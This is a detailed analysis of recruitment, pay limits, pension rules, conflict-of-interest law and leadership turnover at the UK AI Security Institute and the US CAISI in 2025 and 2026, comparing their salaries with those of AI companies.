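On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute's job board had eight entries. Four were expressions of interest, which collect names for posts that may open later. The other four were for a senior software engineer working on chemical and biological risks, an engineering lead on the team that studies AI's influence on people, a research engineer or scientist for a red team, and the leader of a programme on risks from agents. Even if all four posts counted as evaluation engineering, four is a modest number for an institute with more than 100 technical staff.

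The expressions of interest are hard to interpret. AISI's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* was up by July and still up in October. Because it is an open invitation, AISI could have hired several people through it without taking it down, so those three months don't show that a post was hard to fill, as they might for an ordinary advert. The notice gives salaries of up to £145,000, so it is more than a mailing list, but it could represent anything from no jobs to a dozen.

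AISI's own careers page is worse evidence. Under technical roles, the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* showed the line "There are no open roles at this time" on both 10 March and 23 November 2026. AISI was advertising technical posts in March, so the line was wrong then and is not reliable evidence for November. The page probably loads its vacancies with a script and shows this line when the script does not run.

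In December 2025 CAISI invited software engineers, research engineers, biosecurity specialists and measurement experts to register their interest, and in February 2026 it advertised a batch of technical posts. By the autumn it had stopped hiring. Its careers page, which NIST updated on 30 September and which was unchanged on 19 November, lists six teams (agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships), each marked "not hiring at this time". One team still takes part in a fellowship scheme run by the National Academies.

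CAISI may have filled its posts, or it may have run out of money for new ones. The update came on the last day of the fiscal year, when the loan that had topped up CAISI's budget also ended, though the timing could be a coincidence. Either way, CAISI had no vacancies, so counting job adverts would have shown no demand there, even though the White House was asking Congress for 34 more AI posts at NIST.

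Counts taken over a longer period are less affected by chance. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyses three years of adverts, up to March 2026, from a job board for work on reducing AI risks run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. AISI placed 215 of the adverts, about six a month. Of these, 71 had a software engineering label and 45 had labels for both software engineering and research. The board has no label for evaluation skills, so the combination of those two labels is the closest match to an evaluation engineer. All the other public bodies on the board together placed only 20 adverts for software engineers. Six AI companies placed 253, more than three times AISI's 71, though many of those jobs had nothing to do with evaluation.

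The number of adverts open at any time is roughly the number posted each month multiplied by how many months each stays open. At six new adverts a month, the four open in October would each stay up for about three weeks, which is a normal period for accepting applications. So AISI may have been recruiting at its usual pace in October, or it may have slowed down and left adverts up for longer. The calculation is rough because the six a month include policy jobs and possibly some expressions of interest. It also doesn't show how many people AISI hired, since one advert can lead to several hires or none.

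Job advertising across the whole field has grown, but the growth may have slowed. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) gives an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Subtracting the jobs from those two years from Zurek's total leaves roughly 120 a month from January 2025 to early March 2026, if both counts cover the same kinds of job. Some of the early growth came from 80,000 Hours getting better at finding vacancies. The counts also include lawyers, policy analysts and event organisers, so they are weak evidence of demand for engineers who test models.

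### What employers report

METR has made the most direct claim of a shortage. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in 2026 that it lacked talent rather than money. In an older recruitment notice, METR called engineers and researchers with substantial machine-learning experience its main bottleneck. Employers have some reason to stress their need for applicants when recruiting. But Barnes's statement is more credible because a nonprofit that depends on donations would not normally tell its donors that money is not the problem.

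The evidence from the two governments is less specific. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) calls recruitment "a challenge" for AISI and contrasts its salaries with multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, which some of the staff it describes had turned down to join AISI. It gives no figures for vacancies or rejected offers. In *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*, Bloom wrote in the spring of 2026 that he was hiring research scientists and engineers for his AISI team, but he did not say that he was struggling to fill the posts. The US government has formally declared a "severe shortage" of candidates for some technical jobs, a finding that lets agencies hire faster.

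None of the main 2025 and 2026 surveys of AI safety employers identifies evaluation engineers as the hardest people to find. The 38 leaders of organisations in the field surveyed by 80,000 Hours had most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and the European citizens mentioned earlier. This is not strong evidence that evaluation engineers are easy to find, because the survey covered the whole field. A skill that only a few of the 38 organisations needed would not have reached the top of the list, however rare it was.

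Interviews suggest that employers lack experienced people more than any particular technical skill. At the end of 2025, staff at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, some from government bodies. MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports that technical organisations lacked senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can train only a few juniors properly, so the organisations hired people who needed little supervision and turned away promising beginners even when they had the money to hire them. Evaluation expertise came up only as an example of specialist knowledge that could help an outsider get a safety research job at an AI company.

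BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reaches a similar conclusion from a smaller set of interviews. These employers wanted engineers who could turn vague requirements into a working system in an unfamiliar setting. That describes building a new agent evaluation fairly well, although the article does not mention evaluations. Most of the organisations had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries at large technology companies.

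All three sources have a stake in the answer. MATS and BlueDot run training programmes, 80,000 Hours gives careers advice, and BlueDot's article ends by recommending its own course. MATS's main finding runs somewhat against its own interest, however, because it implies that the field already has more junior researchers than it can absorb. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of organisations' publications on hiring, warns that much of the evidence comes from a handful of people and organisations, especially MATS.

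Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. A one-day count at eight employers is not directly comparable with a year's supply of trainees, and many jobs never appear on a public job board. But the gap is wide enough to explain how employers can complain of a shortage while thousands of people are trying to enter the field.

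AI may widen the gap. Managers told MATS Research that experienced engineers got much more out of AI coding agents than beginners, because they could tell when the code was badly designed. The managers expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. An evaluator that used to hire three juniors to write test environments might then want one senior engineer to direct the agents and check their work. There would be fewer vacancies, but they would be harder to fill.

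Some larger organisations in the MATS interviews had enough capacity to take on more people, but were instead kept from growing by internal limits on headcount.

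## How do civil service pay rules limit what the UK institute can offer?

AISI's engineers are civil servants, so the institute cannot simply raise an offer when a good candidate turns it down. It still pays far more than the ordinary civil service scale. In 2026 it advertised technical salaries of £65,000 to £145,000, which is more than other public bodies in London usually pay engineers but much less than some AI companies pay.

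### Grades and pay ranges

The civil service grades that matter for engineers are, in rising order, higher executive officer, senior executive officer, Grade 7 and Grade 6. The senior civil service starts above Grade 6, with deputy directors. The government sets senior pay centrally, but each department sets its own pay ranges for the grades below. In April 2026, DSIT (2026) listed £54,415 to £64,995 for Grade 7 and £67,250 to £79,440 for Grade 6. Median pay for those two grades together was £65,830 across the civil service, according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics* (2026).

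The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) limits how far a department can raise these ranges. The department's pay awards may add no more than 3.5% to its pay bill, and new or larger allowances normally count towards that limit. To exceed it because of trouble recruiting or keeping staff, a department has to make a business case, with data showing that the problem is exceptional and severely threatens a service, and how far pay is causing it. The department also has to find savings that cover the cost in the medium term. The chief secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, then decides.

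Officials can approve a smaller request without a minister if it affects fewer than 500 staff and exceeds the limit by less than one percentage point. AISI is small enough to use this route, but a rise of just under 4.5% would add only about £6,500 to a £145,000 salary.

### The digital pay framework

The government already pays extra for technical skills through the digital, data and technology (DDaT) pay framework. Participating departments match each post to a job on a standard list, assess the postholder's skills, and pay an allowance on top of the base salary. The Home Office's *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)* describes the allowance as non-pensionable and non-contractual, and recruits from outside the civil service always start on the minimum base salary. The allowances do not count towards the 3.5% limit, and departments usually fund them by spending less on contractors. By May 2026,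 36 organisations had adopted the framework, according to a summary of DSIT's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

Like AISI, the Government Digital Service, which builds the government's main website, is part of DSIT. Its *Senior Developer* (2026) advert offers a Grade 7 engineer in London a base salary of £61,620, or up to £90,495 with the allowance. At Grade 6, its *Lead Developer* (2026) advert offers up to £107,159. Other departments offer less. The Ministry of Justice's *Senior Developer* advert from the same summer offers a Grade 7 engineer in London at most £73,875.

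In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), MPs on the Public Accounts Committee doubted that DSIT's planned reforms would fix a digital skills shortage that earlier attempts had not. According to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*, the committee blamed the shortage partly on civil service pay that cannot compete with the private sector. More than a year later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the government's digital workforce still had critical gaps.

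DSIT's most senior official told the Public Accounts Committee in July that digital staff make up about 5% of the civil service, that the government wants 10% by 2030, and that it plans to reform digital pay by the fourth quarter of 2026/27 (Mian, 2026). He also admitted that the government has no clear forecast of how many AI specialists it will need. Both committees focused mainly on the people who build and run public services. Since AISI's technical posts are outside the DDaT framework, the pay reform may not change its salaries.

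### How AISI gets past the ordinary scale

Several 2026 adverts from the AI Security Institute (AISI), including *Research Engineer, AISI*, say it left the framework because the work needs deep technical expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures. This is convincing for a researcher who studies how models deceive people, but less so for a software engineer who maintains cloud systems and writes Python, since the Government Digital Service employs engineers with a similar mix of skills. The exemption's effect on pay matters more than the reason given for it, because it lets AISI offer £145,000 instead of £107,159, the Government Digital Service's highest advertised rate for Grade 6.

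AISI still uses the ordinary scale for base salary. Its Level 5 base is the same as the Government Digital Service's Grade 7 base in London, and its Level 6 and Level 7 base is the same as the Grade 6 base. DSIT expects new entrants to start at the bottom of their pay band, so everyone at the same AISI level has the same base. AISI then adds a technical allowance, paid monthly with the base, to reach the salary it wants to offer. The table gives the full scale AISI was advertising in June 2026, with the pension contribution calculated from the base.

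| Level | Salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

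At Level 7 the allowance is 49% of the salary, and it earns no pension. The employer contributes 28.97% of the base:

0.2897 × £74,605 = £21,613.

If the whole salary counted, the contribution would be

0.2897 × £145,000 = £42,007.

The split therefore costs a Level 7 engineer about £20,400 a year in pension contributions. The pension is one of the civil service's main advantages. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that it effectively closes around half of the pay gap with the private sector. It closes much less of the gap for AISI's technical staff, because the contribution is worth only 15% of a Level 7 salary.

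Some of AISI's own adverts overstate the pension contribution. AISI's careers page and later adverts say that the contribution applies only to the base salary, but the research engineer advert from spring 2026 listed a contribution of £24,624, which is 28.97% of the full £85,000 salary. The base was £42,495, so the contribution would have been about £12,300. The *Head of Core Technology* advert makes the same calculation on £135,000. The error probably came from a standard civil service form that multiplied the headline salary by the pension rate.

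A higher base doesn't necessarily mean higher pay. Between the spring and June adverts, the Level 6 base rose by £5,835, from £68,770 to £74,605, but AISI cut the allowance by the same amount, so the total salary stayed at £125,000 to £135,000. A recruit on the new terms would gain only about £1,700 a year in pension contributions.

### Could AISI pay more than £145,000?

Even the lowest-paid Level 6 engineer earns more than any deputy director on the standard pay range, which the UK government's *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* (2026) sets at £86,000 to £117,800. If a Level 7 engineer became a deputy director, DSIT would need central approval to keep the salary at £145,000. Without it, the engineer would take a pay cut of at least £27,200.

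The government also has an allowance for keeping senior civil servants whose skills are hard to replace, but it would not help AISI recruit engineers. Departments can pay it only to people already in senior posts, and only if there is evidence that the person may leave.

Under HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025), a department also needs approval to offer a new recruit more than £174,000, including allowances. The Treasury describes this as a check rather than a cap. A department should allow at least three weeks for a decision, which is a long time for a candidate with another offer.

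Until July 2025 the threshold was £150,000 (Markson, 2025, *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*). AISI's top rate is just below that figure, perhaps deliberately, though AISI has not explained the choice. If so, the institute could now raise that rate by up to £29,000 without needing this approval, but it would still have to follow the rules on DSIT's total pay bill.

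AISI could probably afford to pay its engineers £174,000. An extra £29,000 each for 100 technical staff would cost £2.9 million a year before employer's taxes, or about 5% of its planned annual budget of £60 million. Fairness is the harder problem, because the Treasury expects departments to keep senior pay consistent across grades and to consider how each decision affects the rest of the public sector. If AISI paid that much, other parts of government that struggle to hire engineers would have good reason to ask for the same.

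In a few cases, AISI may also be able to pay more than its adverts state. When the Treasury approves a higher figure for negotiating with an exceptional candidate, it forbids the department to advertise that figure. The New York Times reported that £145,000 is the maximum for everyone except senior leaders, so any such deals are probably rare.

### What other employers in London pay

AISI pays very well for a public employer. In August 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was looking for a research engineer to build AI agents, design tests for them and run those tests at scale in simulated industrial networks. AISI's cyber team does similar work. The Turing Institute offered £45,505 to £51,241 on a 12-month contract and asked for a master's degree or equivalent experience. AISI's lowest technical salary is almost £14,000 above the top of that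 range.

By contrast, the AI company Anthropic offered a base salary of £250,000 to £270,000 in London in January 2026 for a research engineer or scientist in alignment science, which studies how to make models behave as their developers intend. By the middle of the year, its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advert listed a range of £260,000 to £370,000. The top of the range may have risen by £100,000 because Anthropic wanted to hire more senior people through the same advert, so pay for the same person may not have risen by that much.

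OpenAI's *Researcher, Training* advert, online in June, lists a wider pay range, £170,000 to £445,000, for helping to build models rather than test them. Its *Software Engineer, ChatGPT Infrastructure* advert, for a job closer to AISI's cloud engineering, lists $255,000 to $405,000, or roughly £191,000 to £304,000 at the exchange rate The New York Times used.

Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Gemini Large Scale Pretraining, DeepMind* (2026) offers much less, $147,000 to $210,000 (about £110,000 to £158,000), and asks for only two years' experience. The engineer can work in London or California, but the dollar range may apply only to California. If Google pays similar amounts in London, its base salaries for fairly junior research engineers overlap with AISI's upper levels.

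| Employer and post | Advertised in 2026 | Annual pay | Shares in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute, research engineer | August | £45,505–£51,241 | No |
| Government Digital Service, lead developer | June | £79,655–£107,159 | No |
| AISI, Levels 3 to 7 | June | £65,000–£145,000 | No |
| Google DeepMind, research engineer | July | about £110,000–£158,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI, software engineer | July | about £191,000–£304,000 | Yes |
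| OpenAI, researcher | June | £170,000–£445,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, alignment research engineer or scientist | Mid-2026 | £260,000–£370,000 | Yes |

Anthropic's lowest salary for the alignment post is £115,000 above AISI's highest. An engineer who worked at AISI's top level for two years instead would give up at least £230,000 before tax, not counting company shares. AISI's pension contribution would make up less than a fifth of the difference, even if Anthropic paid no pension.

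None of these companies advertises how much equity it gives, but the equity can be worth more than the salary. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining the institute, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by the spring of 2026 investors were discussing a value of $900 billion. Anyone who held shares throughout would own a smaller fraction of the company, because it issued new ones, but would still have a very large gain. A recruit who owns shares in a company that AISI tests could face the same conflict as Hogarth, and might have to sell them as well as accept a lower salary.

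### Does low pay drive people away?

AISI doesn't appear to publish its staff turnover, so the public evidence on retention comes mostly from a few senior departures. The best documented is Geoffrey Irving's. He led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming a research director at AISI and later its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving gives family reasons for moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to start a nonprofit for alignment research and to keep advising AISI. He called AISI his favourite job so far and did not complain about the pay.

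AISI's careers page also lists Yarin Gal, a professor, as a former research director. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser who helped create the institute, left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had become interim director, replacing Oliver Ilott.

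These cases are poor evidence about engineers. All four men held senior or policy jobs, and AISI's leaders can earn more than its engineers. News outlets would be unlikely to report that a mid-level engineer had left for twice the salary.

Despite these limits, AISI employs people who used to work at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Apple. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads its red team, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Some staff told The New York Times that they saw the work as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they accepted the lower pay partly because they did not expect to stay long. That would make them easier to hire, but AISI would have to replace them often. It is also unclear from these hires how many others refused because of the pay.

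AISI offers more than salary. Its engineers use several companies' models before release and have plenty of computing power. They can publish, work with outside researchers and pursue ideas that have no commercial use. The institute also advertises five days a year for learning, at least 25 days' holiday and direct contact with the prime minister's AI adviser. An AI company would struggle to match that contact for someone who wants to influence government policy.

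AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies, so an engineer may not be able to publish some of their best work. Irving accepts that some research is easier inside an AI company, especially work that needs full access to a model's internals or very large training runs. He once believed that most useful safety research belonged there, but his time at AISI changed his mind. He also thinks government bureaucracy has become less of a problem for the institute because it has earned more freedom through good results.

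The effect of pay on recruitment probably depends on where a candidate works now. A penetration tester, university researcher or government developer may get a large pay rise by joining AISI, while an engineer at an AI company may have to take a large cut. The pay limit is therefore likely to hinder recruitment most for skills that people learn mainly at AI companies, such as elicitation. Senior managers may also be hard to attract. AISI offered £135,000 for someone to lead about 15 software engineers, roughly half the lowest salary Anthropic advertised for a research engineer with no team to manage.

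To win an exception to the pay limit, DSIT would need figures on refused offers and on why engineers leave. Applications for 2026/27 closed on 31 October 2026, the same month the Treasury announced an extra £120 million for AISI. Unless DSIT applied in time, any general rise above the 3.5% limit for AISI's existing staff will probably have to wait for the next pay round, despite the promised money.

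## How do US federal rules limit pay and hiring at CAISI?

CAISI could pay an engineer at most $197,200 in 2026, or about £148,000 at the exchange rate The New York Times used for AISI's budget. That is almost the same as AISI's top technical salary of £145,000, but CAISI's limit comes from an act of Congress, while AISI's figure comes from government pay policy. Federal law also controls how CAISI chooses its staff and which investments they can keep.

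### The General Schedule and NIST's pay bands

The General Schedule is the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees. It has 15 grades with ten steps each, and employees move up the steps mainly by staying in the job. The government adds a locality payment to the basic rate, based on what other employers in the area pay. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) publishes a pay table for each area. Its *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026) lists a locality payment of 46.34% for the San Francisco Bay Area, which brings grade 12 pay to between $111,896 and $145,468.

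The total cannot exceed the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate pay scale for senior political appointees, which is $197,200 in 2026. In San Francisco, grade 15 starts at $184,950. Without the ceiling, each step would add $6,166, and step 10 would pay about $240,000. Everyone from step 3 upwards gets $197,200, so an employee at step 10 loses about $43,000 a year.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has used its own pay system since the late 1980s. It began as an experiment, and Congress made it permanent in 1996. The system sorts jobs into career paths and divides each path into five broad pay bands. Scientists and engineers are in the path called ZP, and their raises depend on performance. The table gives pay ranges from NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026) for non-supervisory staff in the two cities where CAISI has offices.

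| Band | Equivalent federal grades | Washington | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZP-II | 7 to 10 | $57,736–$101,097 | $63,081–$110,456 |
| ZP-III | 11 and 12 | $85,447–$133,142 | $93,358–$145,468 |
| ZP-IV | 13 and 14 | $121,785–$187,093 | $133,060–$197,200 |
| ZP-V | 15 | $169,279–$197,200 | $184,950–$197,200 |

NIST managers have more freedom over pay than most federal managers. An ordinary agency normally starts a new employee at the first step of the grade, but NIST can start a new employee higher in the pay band. It can also pay recruiting and retention allowances, according to the Federal Register's *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2012).

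This freedom matters less in San Francisco, where bands IV and V both end at $197,200 and band V is only $12,250 wide. If CAISI hired an engineer at the top of band IV and later promoted her to band V, she would get no raise. NIST could give her a bonus. Until 2012, it had to give one to high performers whose salaries had reached the top of their band, but it dropped that requirement after a federal pay freeze.

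### What CAISI offered in February 2026

From 3 to 23 February 2026, CAISI's Frontier Assessment team, which evaluates American and foreign models, advertised for a member of technical staff. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) lists the salary as $121,785 to $197,200. According to the pay charts, the lower figure is the bottom of band IV in Washington and the upper figure is the legal maximum.

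An engineer hired in San Francisco would have earned at least $133,060, which is $11,275 more than the advertised minimum. The San Francisco minimum is about £100,000, more than AISI pays at its two lowest technical levels.

CAISI appears to use the same formula for every post in these bands. NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* (2026) offered an identical range. Two months earlier, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* offered $120,579 to $195,200 for an AI research scientist in either city. That range differs from the later one only because federal pay rates rose by about 1% in January. CAISI offered the same range to experts in attacking computer networks and experts in measurement, although one group may be much scarcer than the other. It could still pay one of them more within the range or add an allowance.

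### What AI companies in San Francisco pay

CAISI has an office in downtown San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, so it competes directly with them for staff. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised a software engineering job with a starting salary of $255,000 a year, which is $57,800 more than CAISI can pay anyone.

Google DeepMind's range that month for a fairly junior research engineer, $147,000 to $210,000, was much closer to federal pay. CAISI's San Francisco range for band IV covers most of it, so such an engineer might earn a similar salary at either.

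The companies also give their staff shares, which CAISI cannot do, and even a modest grant could raise an engineer's total pay above the federal ceiling when the salary alone is well below it. If Google paid an engineer $170,000 and added shares worth $50,000 a year, the package would be $22,800 above the ceiling.

The gap widens quickly with experience. Band V requires advanced technical expertise and experience leading technical teams, and it pays between $184,950 and $197,200 in San Francisco. Anthropic's range for alignment researchers and engineers in London starts at £260,000 (about $347,000), and the company is unlikely to pay less in San Francisco, where it is based. METR, which has no shares to give, was offering up to $503,000 in Berkeley. The federal pay ceiling therefore hampers CAISI most when it tries to hire senior people, who employers in this field say are the hardest to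 hire.

### What direct hire removes

In ordinary federal hiring, the agency rates and ranks applicants and gives preference to military veterans, and the manager must choose from the top of the list. An agency with direct-hire authority can skip the ranking. For the February post, NIST promised to send every applicant who met the minimum qualifications to the hiring official. It cited a "severe shortage of candidates" as the reason.

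That finding is much older than CAISI. NIST first tried direct hire as a pilot, then asked the Commerce Department to make it permanent (Federal Register, 2012). The permanent version covered most scientific and engineering posts in band III and above, but not information technology management, the official category for CAISI's technical posts. NIST closed that gap in April 2019 with a notice that put all scientific and engineering occupations in band III and above into a "shortage category" (Federal Register, *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)*, 2019). Nextgov's *NIST Expands Hiring Authorities for Top-Level Tech Talent* (2019) linked the change to a lack of qualified IT professionals across the government.

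The "severe shortage" finding in CAISI's adverts covers NIST physicists as well as people who test AI agents, so it is not evidence that evaluation engineers are especially scarce. The authority also does not extend below band III, so CAISI could not use it to hire new graduates into band II.

| Part of ordinary hiring | Under direct hire |
|---|---|
| Public advert on the federal jobs site | Stays |
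| Check that applicants meet the minimum qualifications | Stays |
| Rating and ranking of applicants | Goes |
| Preference for veterans | Goes |
| Priority for well-qualified federal employees who have lost their jobs | Stays |
| Background check, drug test and financial disclosure | Stays |

### What an applicant still has to do

The minimum qualifications are an awkward fit for AI research. CAISI's post is officially an IT job, so applicants must have IT-related experience that demonstrates attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. NIST also requires a year of specialised experience, equivalent to federal grade 12 for band IV and grade 14 for band V.

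An engineer at a private company has never had a federal grade, so NIST's human resources office has to decide from the résumé whether the engineer's work was equivalent to work at a federal grade. The office reads only the first two pages, and academic researchers often have much longer résumés that list their publications. NIST also asks for the months and weekly hours of each job, and it can reject an applicant whose résumé gives too little detail. A good candidate could fail at this stage without anyone on the evaluation team seeing the application, though NIST has not published figures on how often this happens.

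The required specialised experience can be broad. In a notice for CAISI's Agent Security team, NIST accepted any one of three backgrounds: building software that evaluates, trains or deploys AI; researching deep learning or attacks on machine-learning systems; or finding and fixing security flaws. A penetration tester with no machine-learning experience could therefore qualify.

Applicants can also answer four optional questions in writing. NIST does not score the answers, but applicants must certify that they wrote them without help from a consultant or an AI model.

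Anyone CAISI selects has to be a US citizen and pass a background check. Men born after 1959 must have registered for Selective Service, the system for a possible military draft. Candidates also take a drug test and may face random tests later. Federal tests have long screened for cannabis, which is legal in California, so the testing may put off some candidates in San Francisco.

### A job that may end after a year

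NIST can extend the appointment to four years without advertising the post again. That suits someone who wants a few years in government between other jobs, but the federal pension requires five years of service. A recruit who left government after the full four years would get back their own contributions but no pension.

NIST may also require a one-year trial period, at the end of which the employee loses the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Probationary employees across the civil service used to stay unless a manager decided to dismiss them, but President Trump reversed this default in April 2025.

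When deciding whether to keep a probationary employee, the agency can consider performance and conduct, but also its own needs and goals and the efficiency of the federal service. A good engineer could lose the job because CAISI's priorities had changed. NIST's 2012 rules allow a longer probation, of up to three years, for scientists and engineers, on the grounds that research can take more than a year to judge. Those rules also removed the limited right of probationary staff in these jobs to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal.

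Someone who leaves an AI company for CAISI risks more than a year of lower salary, because they usually give up any shares they have not yet earned. If CAISI did not certify them a year later, they would lose the new job as well.

### Can a recruit keep shares in an AI company?

CAISI's staff must file a confidential financial disclosure report within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Ethics officials check these reports for conflicts of interest. The main law, section 208 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests. Shares belonging to a spouse or a child under 18 count as the employee's own.

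Testing an unreleased model is very likely to be such a matter, because a bad result could delay the release and reduce the developer's revenue. An engineer who owned shares in Anthropic could not safely work on an evaluation of Claude. Comparing several companies' models would raise the same problem, and writing guidelines for the whole industry might too.

An exemption for small holdings lets an employee work on a matter involving a particular company if the employee's family owns no more than $15,000 of publicly traded stock in the companies affected. OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held when CAISI advertised in February 2026, so this exemption would have covered a few thousand dollars of Google stock but no stock in OpenAI or Anthropic. Diversified funds are also exempt.

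A recruit with a larger stake has three options. The first is to stay out of any work that affects the company. But CAISI has perhaps 30 people and only a handful of important developers to test, so it would be paying a scarce specialist who could not do much of the job. The second is to ask for a waiver, which an official can grant if the stake is too small to compromise the employee's work. Someone with most of their savings in one AI company would probably not get one.

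The third option is to sell. Federal employees who get a certificate of divestiture can postpone the capital gains tax if they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. On a gain of $1 million taxed at 20%, that postpones $200,000 in tax. Only people who already work for the government can get the certificate, and they must get it before selling, so a candidate who sells before joining can't postpone the tax. Private shares are also hard to sell quickly, since the company usually controls when its staff can sell and to whom.

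Selling their shares protects recruits from prosecution, but they miss any later growth in the shares' value. For early employees of the leading developers, that growth could be worth far more than the difference in salary.

A separate ethics rule applies even to recruits who own no shares. For a year after leaving an employer, federal staff normally stay out of specific matters involving it, unless their agency decides that the government's need for them outweighs doubts about their impartiality. A former OpenAI engineer might therefore be unable to test OpenAI's models during their first year, when their knowledge of those models would be freshest and they would still be in their trial period.

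Another criminal law bars outsiders from supplementing a federal employee's salary for government work, so a former employer or a donor could not make up the difference in pay either.

### The budget is a tighter limit than the pay ceiling

Even if Congress abolished the pay ceiling, CAISI could not afford to pay much more. Paying 33 people the maximum of $197,200 would cost $6.5 million a year, or 65% of the centre's $10 million appropriation, before benefits, computing or rent. Paying them $255,000, the lowest salary in OpenAI's advert, would cost $8.4 million. CAISI's average salary is presumably below the maximum, and 33 is an upper estimate of its staff, but raising pay to OpenAI's level would still leave little for running evaluations.

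The small budget also makes each departure more damaging. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had lost staff, without saying how many or why. If the centre had about 30 people, losing three would shrink its workforce by a tenth. Low pay may have contributed, but the departures came in a year when CAISI lost two directors and stopped publishing its reports on AI models.

### Two directors in four months

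In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. He was gone within a week, and people involved disagree about what happened.

The Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House forced him out that Thursday because he had worked at Anthropic (reproduced in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days*, 2026). Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication, the Post reported that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised where he had worked.

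The Commerce Department gave a milder account to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since an employee who starts work on Monday may still be completing paperwork on Thursday. They differ on who made the decision. The department did not say why it changed its mind, but the Post's explanation at least accounts for how quickly it did. The Associated Press later wrote simply that the director was hired and then fired within days.

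If the Post's account is right, the episode matters for engineers as well as directors. An engineer at Anthropic could reasonably hesitate to apply, because recruits can resolve a financial conflict by selling shares or staying out of certain tests, but they can't change the fact that they worked for a company the White House dislikes. However, there is no public evidence that any engineer has turned CAISI down for this reason, or that the White House has objected to junior staff.

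Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July, three months after taking over CAISI. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department had not said so in April when its spokesman announced Fall as the next director. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, also became CAISI's acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

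An acting director can hire people, so the vacancy did not by itself stop recruitment. But it probably makes the job less attractive, because candidates cannot know who will set the centre's priorities by the end of the trial year.

### Publishing and the White House

In the summer of 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Members of Congress began asking about the lack of reports in August. The Associated Press found in November that the centre had still not resumed publishing.

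Many researchers use published work to show their next employer what they can do, which matters more in a job that lasts four years at most. CAISI had used publication to attract applicants. Its December 2025 advert listed research papers among the Applied Systems team's products, and at the end of September CAISI still promised peer-reviewed papers on its NIST careers page. AISI continued to publish studies and incident reports throughout the year. The pause probably makes CAISI less attractive by comparison, although no survey or departing employee has publicly confirmed this.

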